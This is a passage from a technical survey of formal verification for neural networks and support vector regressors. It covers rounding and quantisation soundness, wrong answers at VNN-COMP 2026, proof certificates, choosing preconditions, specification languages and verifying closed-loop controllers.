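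Regression is also harder because it may require tighter bounds. A classifier with an output of 5 remains provably correct even if the bound is loose by 4, whereas a regressor's output may have to stay within a narrow tolerance. An output guarantee may also have to cover the whole input domain instead of a small box around one image. SAVer's high success rates on small changes to images are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on such a guarantee.

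Splitting the domain helps affine forms more than intervals. Halving the range in the example to $[0.75, 1.25]$ reduces the affine error from 0.335 to 0.075, while the half-width of the interval bound falls only from 0.674 to 0.360. On small boxes, the excess of the affine bound shrinks with the square of the box's width. If the output stays a small distance $m$ below its limit, the number of parts needed per input therefore grows roughly as $1/\sqrt m$ for affine forms, instead of $1/m$ for intervals.

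Affine forms also work well for proving monotonicity, which involves comparing the outputs for two inputs that differ in a single coordinate. The other coordinates have the same symbols in both computations, so subtracting one output from the other cancels much of their effect.

### One specification for several verifiers

SAVer, Marabou and general-purpose SMT solvers require different input formats. CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA List, lets a user write a property once and translates it for each tool. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that supported SAVer for support vector machines and Marabou and PyRAT for networks. The user writes the property in WhyML, a language for specifying and verifying ordinary programs. If a verifier searches for counterexamples, as Marabou does, CAISAR negates the property automatically,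 which removes one source of user error. It can also run several verifiers on the same property and describe systems in which a network passes its output to a support vector machine.

By 2025 CAISAR could translate specifications for nine verifiers. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains how it converts a support vector machine into the same kind of operation graph that it uses for networks. CAISAR can export these graphs in the ONNX format, which could allow network verifiers to handle support vector machines. The paper describes classifiers, but a regressor would need only the weighted sum, without the votes. The conversion solves the format problem, but the verifier must still be able to bound squares and exponentials tightly.

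One CAISAR example requires two networks with five inputs to give outputs within 0.125 of each other. Since CAISAR treats every model as a function from vectors to vectors, the same kind of specification could in principle compare a network with the support vector regressor it is meant to replace.

### Few tools for kernels, many for networks

Research on proofs for support vector models appears sparse. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning dealt with trained neural networks. In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues counted more than 20 machine-learning verification tools produced, upgraded or abandoned in under five years. They chose SAVer because it was the first tool they knew of for support vector machines. Liu and colleagues had only SAVer to compare their program with, whereas network verifiers have an annual competition with shared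 benchmarks.

Recent work on the robustness of kernel models also relies on attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel classifiers and neural networks on image and tabular data. The kernel classifiers consistently kept more of their accuracy than networks with standard training, by up to 40 percentage points on tasks with more than two classes. On some datasets they came close to networks trained to resist attacks.

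Attacks can't prove robustness, but Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change to individual images that altered the prediction. The size of that change is an upper limit on the classifier's robustness around the image, and a verifier such as SDVer gives a lower limit. Running an attack and a verifier on the same classifier would show how much of the steep fall in SAVer's results is due to loose bounds.

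## When a verdict of "proved" can be wrong

A verifier may report "proved" for a guarantee that the deployed model violates. The program that runs the model may round numbers that the proof treated as exact, the verifier may contain a bug, or a numerical tolerance may have caused the verifier to check a different property from the one intended.

### Rounding in the deployed model

Most proofs treat a model as a function on real numbers, but computers usually run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$ but not the next one, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

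Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons:

$$h_1=h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(2^{24}x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0\cdot x+1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2-h_3$$

In real arithmetic $y=1$ for every $x$, so a verifier can correctly prove $y\ge0.5$. At $x=1$, a program that adds from left to right rounds $2^{24}+1$ down to $2^{24}$, subtracts $2^{24}$ and outputs 0. A program that subtracts $h_3$ from $h_1$ first outputs 1. Both programs run the same network, and the user may not know which order a software library uses.

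Trained networks rarely have weights this large. Support vector regressors are more exposed, because their coefficients sum to zero and large terms often cancel. When a program adds $n$ terms $t_i$ in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about

$$(n-1)\cdot2^{-24}\sum_i|t_i|$$

whatever the order. For a regressor with 100 coefficients that average 5 and 100 that average −5, the sum of the absolute values can reach 1,000, so the error could be as large as 0.012. That matters if the output should lie between 0 and 1 and the proof has no margin. With 64-bit numbers, the same bound is about $2\times10^{-11}$.

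If the total rounding error, including errors in the kernel values, is at most $e$, then proving $y\le t-e$ in real arithmetic guarantees that the deployed output is at most $t$.

### Rounding in the verifier

The verifier also rounds, which can lead it to accept a false guarantee. Suppose a model's output $y$ is the sum of three neurons that each output $x/3$, for $x$ from 0 to 1. The true maximum of $y$ is 1. If the verifier rounds each neuron's upper bound to the nearest hundredth, it calculates a maximum of $0.33+0.33+0.33=0.99$ and wrongly reports $y\le0.995$ as proved.

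Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so each neuron's upper bound becomes 0.34 and the output's becomes 1.02. These bounds are looser than necessary but correct. The interval also contains the output of any program that performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision, because rounding to the nearest value never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up. A program that adds in a different order needs a separate argument.

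Few developers of VNN-COMP verifiers claim this kind of protection. PyRAT's developers claimed it without restriction in their 2025 description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. That year they ran the tool on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 they switched to a machine with one, and their description now limits the claim to CPU calculations.

### Quantised models

Rounding errors are much larger in quantised models. Quantisation replaces each number in a model with a whole multiple of a fixed fraction, such as 1/64, so that a small device can run the model with integer arithmetic. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example with two ReLU neurons:

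$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+4x_2)$$

The output must be at least 2.7 at the input $(0.749, 0.498)$. In exact arithmetic it is 2.745. If the device rounds both inputs down to multiples of 1/64, they become 0.734375 and 0.484375, and the output falls to about 2.69. If it rounds them to the nearest multiple instead, they become 0.75 and 0.5, and the output is 2.75. Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends on how the device rounds, which the formula for $f$ doesn't specify.

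In this example the whole error comes from the inputs, so attempting the proof with a precondition widened to include all inputs up to 1/64 below the given ones would have revealed the violation. Rounding between layers is harder to cover this way.

A property that holds at one precision can also fail at a higher one. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 at one, two and three binary places. If the output must not exceed 0.35, the exact value and the two-place value pass, but the one-place and three-place values fail. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) use this effect to build a small classifier that is robust around one input with one or three binary places but not with two. Around another input, it is robust only with two.

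Their verifier therefore encodes the integer arithmetic exactly, including every truncation, and passes it to an SMT solver that reasons about individual bits. They tested it on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and allowed each pixel to change by one or two of its 256 grey levels. For comparison, they ran Reluplex on the original network and counted how often its verdict of "robust" was wrong for the quantised one:

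| Bits per number | "Robust" for the original, false for the quantised network | Median time of the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

The percentages are out of 244 images, so 0.4% is a single image. Much of the 25% at 6 bits seems to reflect a loss of accuracy. The 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of the unchanged images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the original, and running it on a test set would have revealed that without any proof. The errors at 9 and 10 bits are harder to notice because those networks were about as accurate as the original.

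In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues studied a regressor that predicts students' mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They calculated how far its prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The largest possible change was 15 points with 9 or 10 bits per number, 16 with 8 bits, and 21 with 6 or 7. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 throughout. A guarantee of "at most 16 points" would therefore be true with 8 bits and false with 7, and the failure would not be apparent from the test error.

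Exact checks of this kind soon become too slow. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, every check with 7 or more bits exceeded the 16-hour limit. Sena and colleagues write the precondition and postcondition as program statements in the C code that runs the network. Tools for ordinary software can then check the arithmetic the device will perform. They report that they can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour.

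### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

Verifiers are large programs, and like other programs they contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list the answers that the competition rejected in the regular track in 2026:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The count includes both false proofs and reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. In the second case, the guarantee may still be violated. The published totals don't separate the two, but the results for individual benchmarks give some clues.

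Agate received no credit for any violation. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 662 violations and Agate had 661 rejected answers, which suggests that Agate detected the violations but reported them incorrectly. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes part of the poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The bug probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Agate also had 15 rejected answers on a benchmark about electric power networks, where α,β-CROWN proved all but seven of the 69 guarantees. At least eight of those 15 answers must therefore have claimed violations of guarantees that α,β-CROWN proved.

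Most of the errors by NeuralSAT (86 of 94) and nnenum (54 of 58) also occurred on the sentence classifiers. Each error cancelled the points from 15 correct answers.

Five tools had no rejected answers, including Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

A verifier can be unsound even if the organisers have never caught it in a false proof, because they usually don't know the right answer. They notice a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, and otherwise it earns full points. On ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 guarantees, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases in which a search found a counterexample, and they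 warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

A tool can give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox, for example, searches for the largest and smallest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers "unsat" if every output it finds is within the limits. This is a form of testing, and its developer says that these answers are unsound. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs.

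Developers can catch some verifier bugs themselves. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks each result against the bounds it calculated. A value outside its bounds reveals an error in the verifier, but finding none doesn't prove the verifier correct, because the check covers only the sampled inputs.

### Planted counterexamples

A better test uses queries with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks are built from logical formulas, has 50 true guarantees and 50 false ones. CORA's only rejected answer and all 14 of SuperSimple's came from this benchmark.

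The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, a benchmark that includes false guarantees that look true because their planted counterexamples are hard to find with the usual search method, projected gradient descent. This method starts at a permitted input and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, without leaving the permitted region. It works well when the slope of the network leads towards a counterexample.

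A narrow bump shows how a counterexample can escape such a search:

$$y=1000\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.700)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.701)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.702)\big)$$

For $x$ from 0 to 1, the output $y$ is zero except between 0.700 and 0.702, where it rises to 1 and falls again. The guarantee $y\le0.5$ fails only on an interval of length 0.001. Outside the bump the slope is zero, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. If ten inputs must all fall into intervals this narrow, random sampling would find a violation about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A verifier that wrongly discards the small region around the bump will therefore report "proved", and an ordinary search will not find the violation it missed.

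The 2026 results suggest that the planted counterexamples were well hidden. SuperSimple, which searches only by projected gradient descent, found none among the 60 queries. PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. Eight of NeuralSAT's rejected answers and α,β-CROWN's only rejected answer came from this benchmark.

### Tolerances that change the question

Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample that satisfied the constraints to within a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. The ReLU network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ never exceeds 1 on the unit square, so $y\le1$ is true there. But at $(1.0001, 0.5)$, just outside the square, the output is 1.0002. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, this point would count as a counterexample even if another tool had correctly proved the guarantee.

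In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, which rules out $(1.0001,0.5)$. They then ran the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output also satisfied the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct and could show that another tool's proof was false. If the output missed by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample couldn't overturn a proof.

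So for the guarantee $y\le1$, a tool could submit $(1,0.5)$, where the output is exactly 1, and score as much as a tool that proved the guarantee. The rule protects the correct proof but does not decide which answer is right. Ladner and colleagues accept this as a compromise. The reference program works with rounded numbers, so another program could give a different verdict on an output very close to the limit.

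Solver tolerances cause similar problems. A mixed-integer solver normally treats a value very close to a whole number as whole. Suppose it accepts $a=0.00001$ as 0, and a careless encoding uses the bound $u=1{,}000{,}000$. The constraint $h\le u\,a$ then lets a supposedly inactive neuron output 10. This can produce a false counterexample, which running the model once on that input will reveal. The solver produces a false proof if it drops a branch whose maximum exceeds the limit by less than the solver's tolerance, and no single run of the model is certain to reveal that error.

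### A certificate for one case

Marabou's checkable proofs use lists of multipliers, called Farkas certificates, that turn the constraints of a closed case into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The multipliers must be non-negative for inequalities but may have either sign for equations.

Take the guarantee $y\le1.25$ for the small ReLU network, in the case where both neurons are active. A counterexample with $y\ge1.25$ would have to satisfy all of these constraints:

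| Constraint | Origin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $y-h_1-h_2=0$ | output | 1 |
| $h_1-x_1+x_2=0$ | first neuron, active | 1 |
| $h_2-x_1-x_2=-1$ | second neuron, active | 1 |
| $x_1\le1$ | precondition | 2 |
| $-y\le-1.25$ | negated postcondition | 1 |

Adding the multiplied constraints cancels every variable on the left and gives $-1+2-1.25=-0.25$ on the right, which leaves $0\le-0.25$. No input can satisfy the constraints, so this case contains no counterexample.

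The verifier may have searched for a long time to find the multipliers, but a checker only has to confirm that each constraint belongs to the problem, that no inequality has a negative multiplier, and that the sum is impossible. It can do this with exact fractions. A multiplier with a small rounding error can still work. If the verifier reports 1.999 instead of 2, the sum becomes $-0.001x_1\le-0.251$, which still contradicts $x_1\le1$ because it requires $x_1\ge251$.

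### A tree of certificates

A complete proof needs a certificate for every case. In the small network, the verifier can split on the first neuron and, where that neuron is active, on the second, which gives a tree with two splits and three closed branches. The checker must also confirm that every split covers both states of a neuron, because valid certificates for the listed cases don't prove the guarantee if another case is missing. In the branch where the first neuron is inactive, the checker needs a rule beyond linear arithmetic, because the proof uses the bound $h_2\le1$, which relies on the definition of the ReLU.

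The trees for real networks are large. Marabou's proofs for the aircraft networks average about 13,000 closed cases. If every case needed one 8-byte multiplier for each of the 300 neurons, a proof would take about 31 megabytes, while a counterexample takes 40 bytes for its five input values. Many multipliers are zero in practice, so a good format can save space, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of splits.

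For support vector regressors, the multipliers from Lagrangian duality could serve the same purpose. In the earlier example with two Gaussian terms, the multiplier 0.6734 gives an upper bound of 0.8842. A checker would only have to bound two functions of one variable to confirm it. These functions contain exponentials, so the checker would need outward rounding as well as exact fractions.

A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier's search, heuristics or floating-point arithmetic, whether an expert or an AI system wrote the verifier. One must still trust the checker and the translation of the model file into constraints. A certificate that assumes exact real arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program.

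VNN-COMP doesn't yet ask for certificates. The developers of Marabou and of NeuralSAT have each published work on generating them, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof with every "unsat" answer as a longer-term goal.

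## Where the conditions come from, and what a proof leaves out

A proof establishes only its formula, and a model can satisfy that formula without being useful. A network with the robot arm's six inputs, but with output weights and an output bias of zero, predicts 0 metres for every set of joint angles. It therefore meets the range of ±0.35 metres that Pulina and Tacchella's trained network violated. It is also perfectly robust, and monotone in every input, because its output never changes. A support vector regressor whose coefficients are all zero behaves the same way. A verifier would prove these guarantees immediately for either model.

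### Adding accuracy

If a reference function $g$ exists, accuracy becomes an ordinary guarantee:

$$\forall x\;\big(\mathrm{pre}(x)\rightarrow|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\big)$$

The solver then needs constraints for $g$ as well as for $f$. For the robot arm, $g$ is the geometric formula for the hand's position. Zakrzewski was replacing look-up tables, so he could compare the networks with the tables.

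In most applications nobody has such a function. Xie and colleagues point out that anyone who could define a stop sign in terms of pixels could program a detector from the definition and wouldn't need machine learning. The exceptions are tasks where learning is only a convenience. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace describes examples from aviation, where some simple functions have alternative implementations and a network only saves memory or computing time.

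Without $g$, one can still bound the error by assuming a limit on how fast the unknown target $t$ changes. Suppose exact measurements of $t$ are available at some points, and $f$ is within 0.02 of each. If the slopes of $f$ and $t$ never exceed $L_f$ and $L_t$, then at distance $r$ from the nearest measurement

$$|f(x)-t(x)|\le0.02+(L_f+L_t)\,r$$

For the small network $f(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1)$, $L_f$ is 1/4. If $L_t$ is also 1/4, measurements at 0, 1 and 2 give a bound of 0.27, which is larger than any output of the network. Measuring every 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.045 and takes only 21 measurements for one input. A grid with 21 values for each of six inputs would take about 86 million measurements.

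The value of $L_t$ is also an assumption about the world. No finite set of measurements can confirm it, because the target could have a narrow spike between two measured points.

### Choosing the precondition

Sensor limits are the easiest starting point. Cofer calls an operating domain simple if it consists of a few well-defined sensor readings, each with a minimum and a maximum. The resulting box covers everything the sensors can report, including combinations that never occur in normal use. If two temperature sensors run from 0 to 100 degrees and always agree to within 2 degrees, their readings fill less than 4% of the square. A counterexample in the rest of the square can occur only if a sensor is faulty, so it matters only if the guarantee should cover faults.

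Some inputs can never occur. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, give the example of a cancer-risk model that accepts a 1,000-year-old patient, 110% of whose immediate family have died of cancer. Limits on each input exclude this patient, but a box with ages from 0 to 100 years and weights from 3 to 150 kilograms still contains a newborn who weighs 150 kilograms. Adding a condition such as "weight is at most 10 plus 10 times age" excludes the newborn too. Because this condition is linear, solvers for linear constraints can use it directly.

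Another option is to build the precondition from data. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term "data manifold" for the set of inputs a network will actually receive, and note that this set rarely has a precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute, a union of small regions around the training examples, can leave most of the input space uncovered. For example, if six inputs are each scaled from 0 to 1, then 10,000 boxes, each centered on a training example and extending 0.05 in every direction, fill at most 1% of the space.

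For a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1, the exact precondition is $x=0\vee x=1$, and each such input doubles the number of cases. Engineers therefore often write $0\le x\le1$ instead. A proof for the whole interval also covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at $x=0.97$ doesn't correspond to a valid input.

### Physical units and scaled inputs

Most training programs rescale the inputs so that quantities in different units have similar sizes. An engineer may state limits in kilopascals, but the model receives scaled numbers, so someone has to convert the limits to the same scale.

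Suppose the small logistic network receives a scaled pressure,

$$x=\frac{p-100}{50}$$

and its output must be at least 0.14 for pressures $p$ from 100 to 250 kilopascals. The correct precondition is $0\le x\le3$. An engineer who takes the divisor from a newer dataset, and uses 75 instead of 50, will write $0\le x\le2$. The verifier then reports "proved", and it is right about the formula, since the smallest output on that interval is 0.150. But at 250 kilopascals the deployed program calculates $x=3$, and the output is 0.072. The proof covers pressures only up to 200.

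The verifier can't detect this mistake, because the number 50 appears in neither the model file nor the specification. A good remedy is to move the scaling into the first layer. The network becomes

$$\sigma(0.02p-2)-\sigma(0.02p-3)$$

and the precondition is simply $100\le p\le250$. For a Gaussian-kernel regressor, one can store the support vectors in physical units and replace $\gamma$ in coordinate $j$ by $\gamma/s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the divisor for that coordinate.

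Output limits and tolerances also need to be converted between scaled and physical units. If a model's scaled output never exceeds 3, a limit of 45 degrees entered as 45 will hold trivially. In the pressure example, a robustness tolerance of 0.1 on the scaled input means 5 kilopascals.

### Outside the precondition

For an input outside the precondition, the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs. A runtime check can close this gap. Before each call, the program tests whether the input meets the precondition. If it doesn't, the program uses a fallback, such as a fixed safe value or an older controller:

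$$F(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }\mathrm{pre}(x)\\ \text{fallback}(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the fallback always meets the postcondition, then $F$ meets it for every input. The check takes $2n$ comparisons for a box with $n$ inputs.

The program that checks the inputs must examine the numbers the model will receive, after any scaling and rounding. A failed sensor may send the floating-point value "not a number", for which every comparison with a limit is false, so a program that rejects inputs below the minimum or above the maximum will let it through. A program that accepts only inputs between the limits will reject it.

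A range check won't catch a sensor that is stuck at a plausible value. Cofer lists statistical monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. Such a monitor can reduce risk, but it extends the proof only if the verifier included the monitor's acceptance rule in the precondition.

Another option is to check what a decision would lead to. In a flight demonstration that Cofer describes, a network and a conventional backup planner each generated a plan to avoid another aircraft. A separate program predicted the paths of both aircraft and selected one of the plans. The tests included a deliberately defective network. This arrangement requires no proof about the network, but the predictor must be trustworthy and the backup plan must still be safe when the switch happens.

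### From the postcondition back to the inputs

One can compute a precondition from the postcondition instead of guessing one and checking it. The set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy the postcondition is called its preimage. It is also called the weakest precondition, because any precondition that guarantees the postcondition must lie inside it.

Take the small ReLU network on the unit square,

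$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

with the postcondition $y\le0.5$. Solving this inequality in each of the four triangles and joining the results gives

$$x_1\le0.75,\qquad x_1-x_2\le0.5,\qquad x_1+x_2\le1.5$$

These inputs make up exactly 68.75% of the square. A runtime check needs only the three inequalities and the bounds of the square.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method does this for larger ReLU networks. It divides a region of inputs into pieces on which the network is linear and solves each piece exactly. To limit the number of pieces, they consider only two-dimensional regions, with the other inputs fixed or tied to these two. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the method computed the exact preconditions within seconds. A map of these preconditions by intruder position showed a band behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advised a weak left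 turn, towards the intruder.

The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger problems need approximations. An under-approximation lies inside the preimage, and an over-approximation contains it. In the example, the half of the square with $x_1\le0.5$ is an under-approximation, so it is a valid precondition. The region $x_1\le0.75$ is an over-approximation. It isn't a valid precondition, but every input outside it breaks the postcondition.

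*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both kinds. It encloses the network between linear functions, splits the input region or the state of a neuron, and repeats. This produces non-overlapping regions with flat sides. PREMAP splits to bring the volume of the approximation closer to that of the true preimage, whereas standard verifiers split to find the worst input. With new rules for choosing which input to split, it reached the same precision as the earlier version in 49.7% of the computation time on average.

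The volumes can also prove or refute a claim that at least a given share of inputs meets the postcondition. For the small network, the over-approximation covers 75% of the square, which refutes a claim of 80%. Proving a claim of 65% would require the under-approximation to grow from 50% to at least 65% of the square. These shares of volume equal probabilities only if every input in the square is equally likely in service.

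A computed precondition describes the inputs for which the model behaves acceptably, and these may not include every input it will receive in use. An engineer still has to check for inputs the precondition doesn't cover, and retrain the model or provide a fallback for them.

### Letting a second network define the concept

Some requirements have no usable formula at all. Xie and colleagues want to prove that a car's network $f$ decelerates whenever the camera image shows a stop sign. They train a second network $g$ to recognise stop signs and use it in the specification:

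$$\forall x\;\big(g(x)=\text{yes}\rightarrow f(x)=\text{decelerate}\big)$$

Since $g$ is also a network, a verifier can translate both networks into constraints and search for an image that $g$ accepts but for which $f$ doesn't decelerate. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou and tested it with networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

The guarantee now depends on $g$. If $g$ fails to detect a sign covered in snow, $f$ may also fail to respond to it without violating the formula. If $g$ never outputs "yes", every controller passes. And if $g$ outputs "yes" for an image of random noise, the verifier may report a counterexample that no camera will produce. Xie and colleagues recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification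 bodies could supply reference networks.

I think the proof still has some value. Once the formula holds, $f$ can fail to decelerate for a stop sign only if $g$ misses the sign, so the failure rate of $f$ is at most the miss rate of $g$. That miss rate has to come from testing, and one could have tested $f$ on the same images, so the gain is small for a single controller. It is larger if many controllers, or many retrained versions of one, share a thoroughly tested reference network.

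A specification network can also restrict the precondition to familiar inputs, which would exclude many meaningless counterexamples. The guarantee again depends on the specification network, because the proof does not cover unusual but real inputs that this network rejects.

### Are specification languages the obstacle?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that research has put algorithms first and neglected the languages for stating what to prove. They mainly criticise version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, which had no grammar, allowed only one network per query, and required long specifications. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines for an image classifier, and few people would notice an error in them. A specification also couldn't refer to a dataset, even though many preconditions consist of regions around data.

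They also describe an "embedding gap" between a program's objects, such as speeds and switches, and the vectors that a network receives. Closing this gap requires three proofs. The first shows that the network has some property stated in terms of vectors. The second shows that this implies a property in the problem's own terms, once the conversions of inputs and outputs are included. The third shows that this second property makes the whole program correct. Verifiers supply only the first proof. Attempting the second would have exposed the scaling mistake above.

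Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB addresses only part of this complaint. Its grammar still contains only networks and assertions, so datasets and scaling must come from elsewhere. Roy and colleagues also report that, as of 2026, a working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of a safety-related part of ONNX had not announced a release date.

Higher-level specification languages, such as CAISAR's, let the user load a dataset and apply a property to each example. Vehicle, which has a strict type system, can also detect a vector of the wrong length before verification starts. The user states how physical quantities convert to and from network inputs, and Vehicle generates the low-level queries. It can then pass the verification result to Agda for a proof about the surrounding program. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle was the only existing attempt to bridge the embedding gap, though it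 worked with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

Better languages would prevent many translation errors, as Cordeiro and colleagues argue, but they can't supply missing knowledge. An engineer who doesn't know the true remaining life of a bearing can't write an accuracy guarantee for it in any notation. A constant function can also still satisfy a correctly typed specification that only restricts the output range.

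### What practitioners specify

The bearing example comes from an April 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace on formal methods for machine learning in aviation. The report uses a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, and no formula gives the correct answer in advance. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) formalises requirements for this estimator, including stability and monotonicity. These two requirements concern how the estimate changes with the input and don't require it to be accurate.

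In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) also had to replace properties of the whole input domain with local ones around the points of a test dataset. They left it to future work to determine how well the local properties approximate the global ones. EASA concludes that formal methods can support several of its certification objectives but the tools must scale better to models with many inputs.

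Familiar terms can have different meanings in aviation and machine learning. In the draft aviation standard that Cofer outlines, "stability" means that small changes around a training point have small effects, which machine-learning researchers call robustness. In the draft, "robustness" concerns inputs near the boundary of the operating domain. A supplier and a regulator could therefore agree on a "robustness proof" and have different formulas in mind.

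Practitioners also specify what they expect a controller to do in particular situations. Cofer describes a Marabou check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away, as intended, when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it did not always do so when the other aircraft approached head-on at the minimum distance.

At Intel, engineers have used formal checks to choose designs. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024), in *SMLP*, describe an open-source tool that Intel has applied to hardware at the analog level. SMLP works on a model trained from samples of a system's inputs and outputs. It distinguishes the settings $p$ that a designer controls from the inputs $x$ that the designer doesn't. A typical task is to find a setting that works for all permitted inputs, and still works if the actual setting is slightly off:

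$$\exists p\;\forall p'\,\forall x\;\big((\|p'-p\|\le r\wedge\mathrm{pre}(x))\rightarrow\mathrm{post}(f(p',x))\big)$$

In the small ReLU network, let $x_1$ be the setting and $x_2$ an input between 0 and 1, and require $y\le0.5$. The largest output for a given setting is $x_1$ itself, so $x_1=0.5$ meets the limit with no margin for error. If the setting can be off by up to $r=0.1$, the designer must choose 0.4 or less. This result holds for the trained model, so the designer still has to confirm the chosen setting on the real system or in a detailed simulation.

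### One call and many

A controller's output changes the system, and the changed system supplies the next input. A guarantee for each separate call doesn't by itself keep such a loop safe. Suppose a system's state $s$ must stay between −1 and 1, and after each call it becomes

$$s_{\text{next}}=1.2\,s+f(s)$$

A verifier has proved that $|f(s)|\le1$ whenever $|s|\le1$. The constant controller $f(s)=0$ meets this guarantee, but under it a state that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and then 1.037, which is outside the safe range. From then on the precondition is false, so the guarantee no longer restricts the controller.

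The remedy is to put the system into the postcondition:

$$\forall s\;\big(|s|\le1\rightarrow|1.2\,s+f(s)|\le1\big)$$

The formula still covers only one call, but it now implies permanent safety, because a state that starts in the safe range is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step. The controller $f(s)=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, which equals $-0.5s$, satisfies the formula because the next state is $0.7s$. Even with an unknown disturbance of up to 0.2 in each step, the state never exceeds 0.9 after the first step. However, if the true factor is 1.6, the state grows by 10% per step, and the proof does not apply because it assumed a factor of 1.2.

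For real controllers, it can be hard to find a set of states that the system never leaves, so one can instead follow the system for a fixed number of steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this for three controllers, including one that must keep a pendulum upright. Their method verified significantly more steps than Reluplex in the same time, and it found that one controller violated the safety requirement. A proof for $K$ steps does not cover step $K+1$, and if the verifier uses enclosures, the errors from each step widen the set of states for the next.

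Physical systems also keep moving between calls to the controller, so a pendulum proven to stay above the horizontal at every call could still dip below it in between. Verifying such systems means combining the network with differential equations. Cordeiro and colleagues list tools for this, including CORA and NNV, which compete in a separate annual competition.
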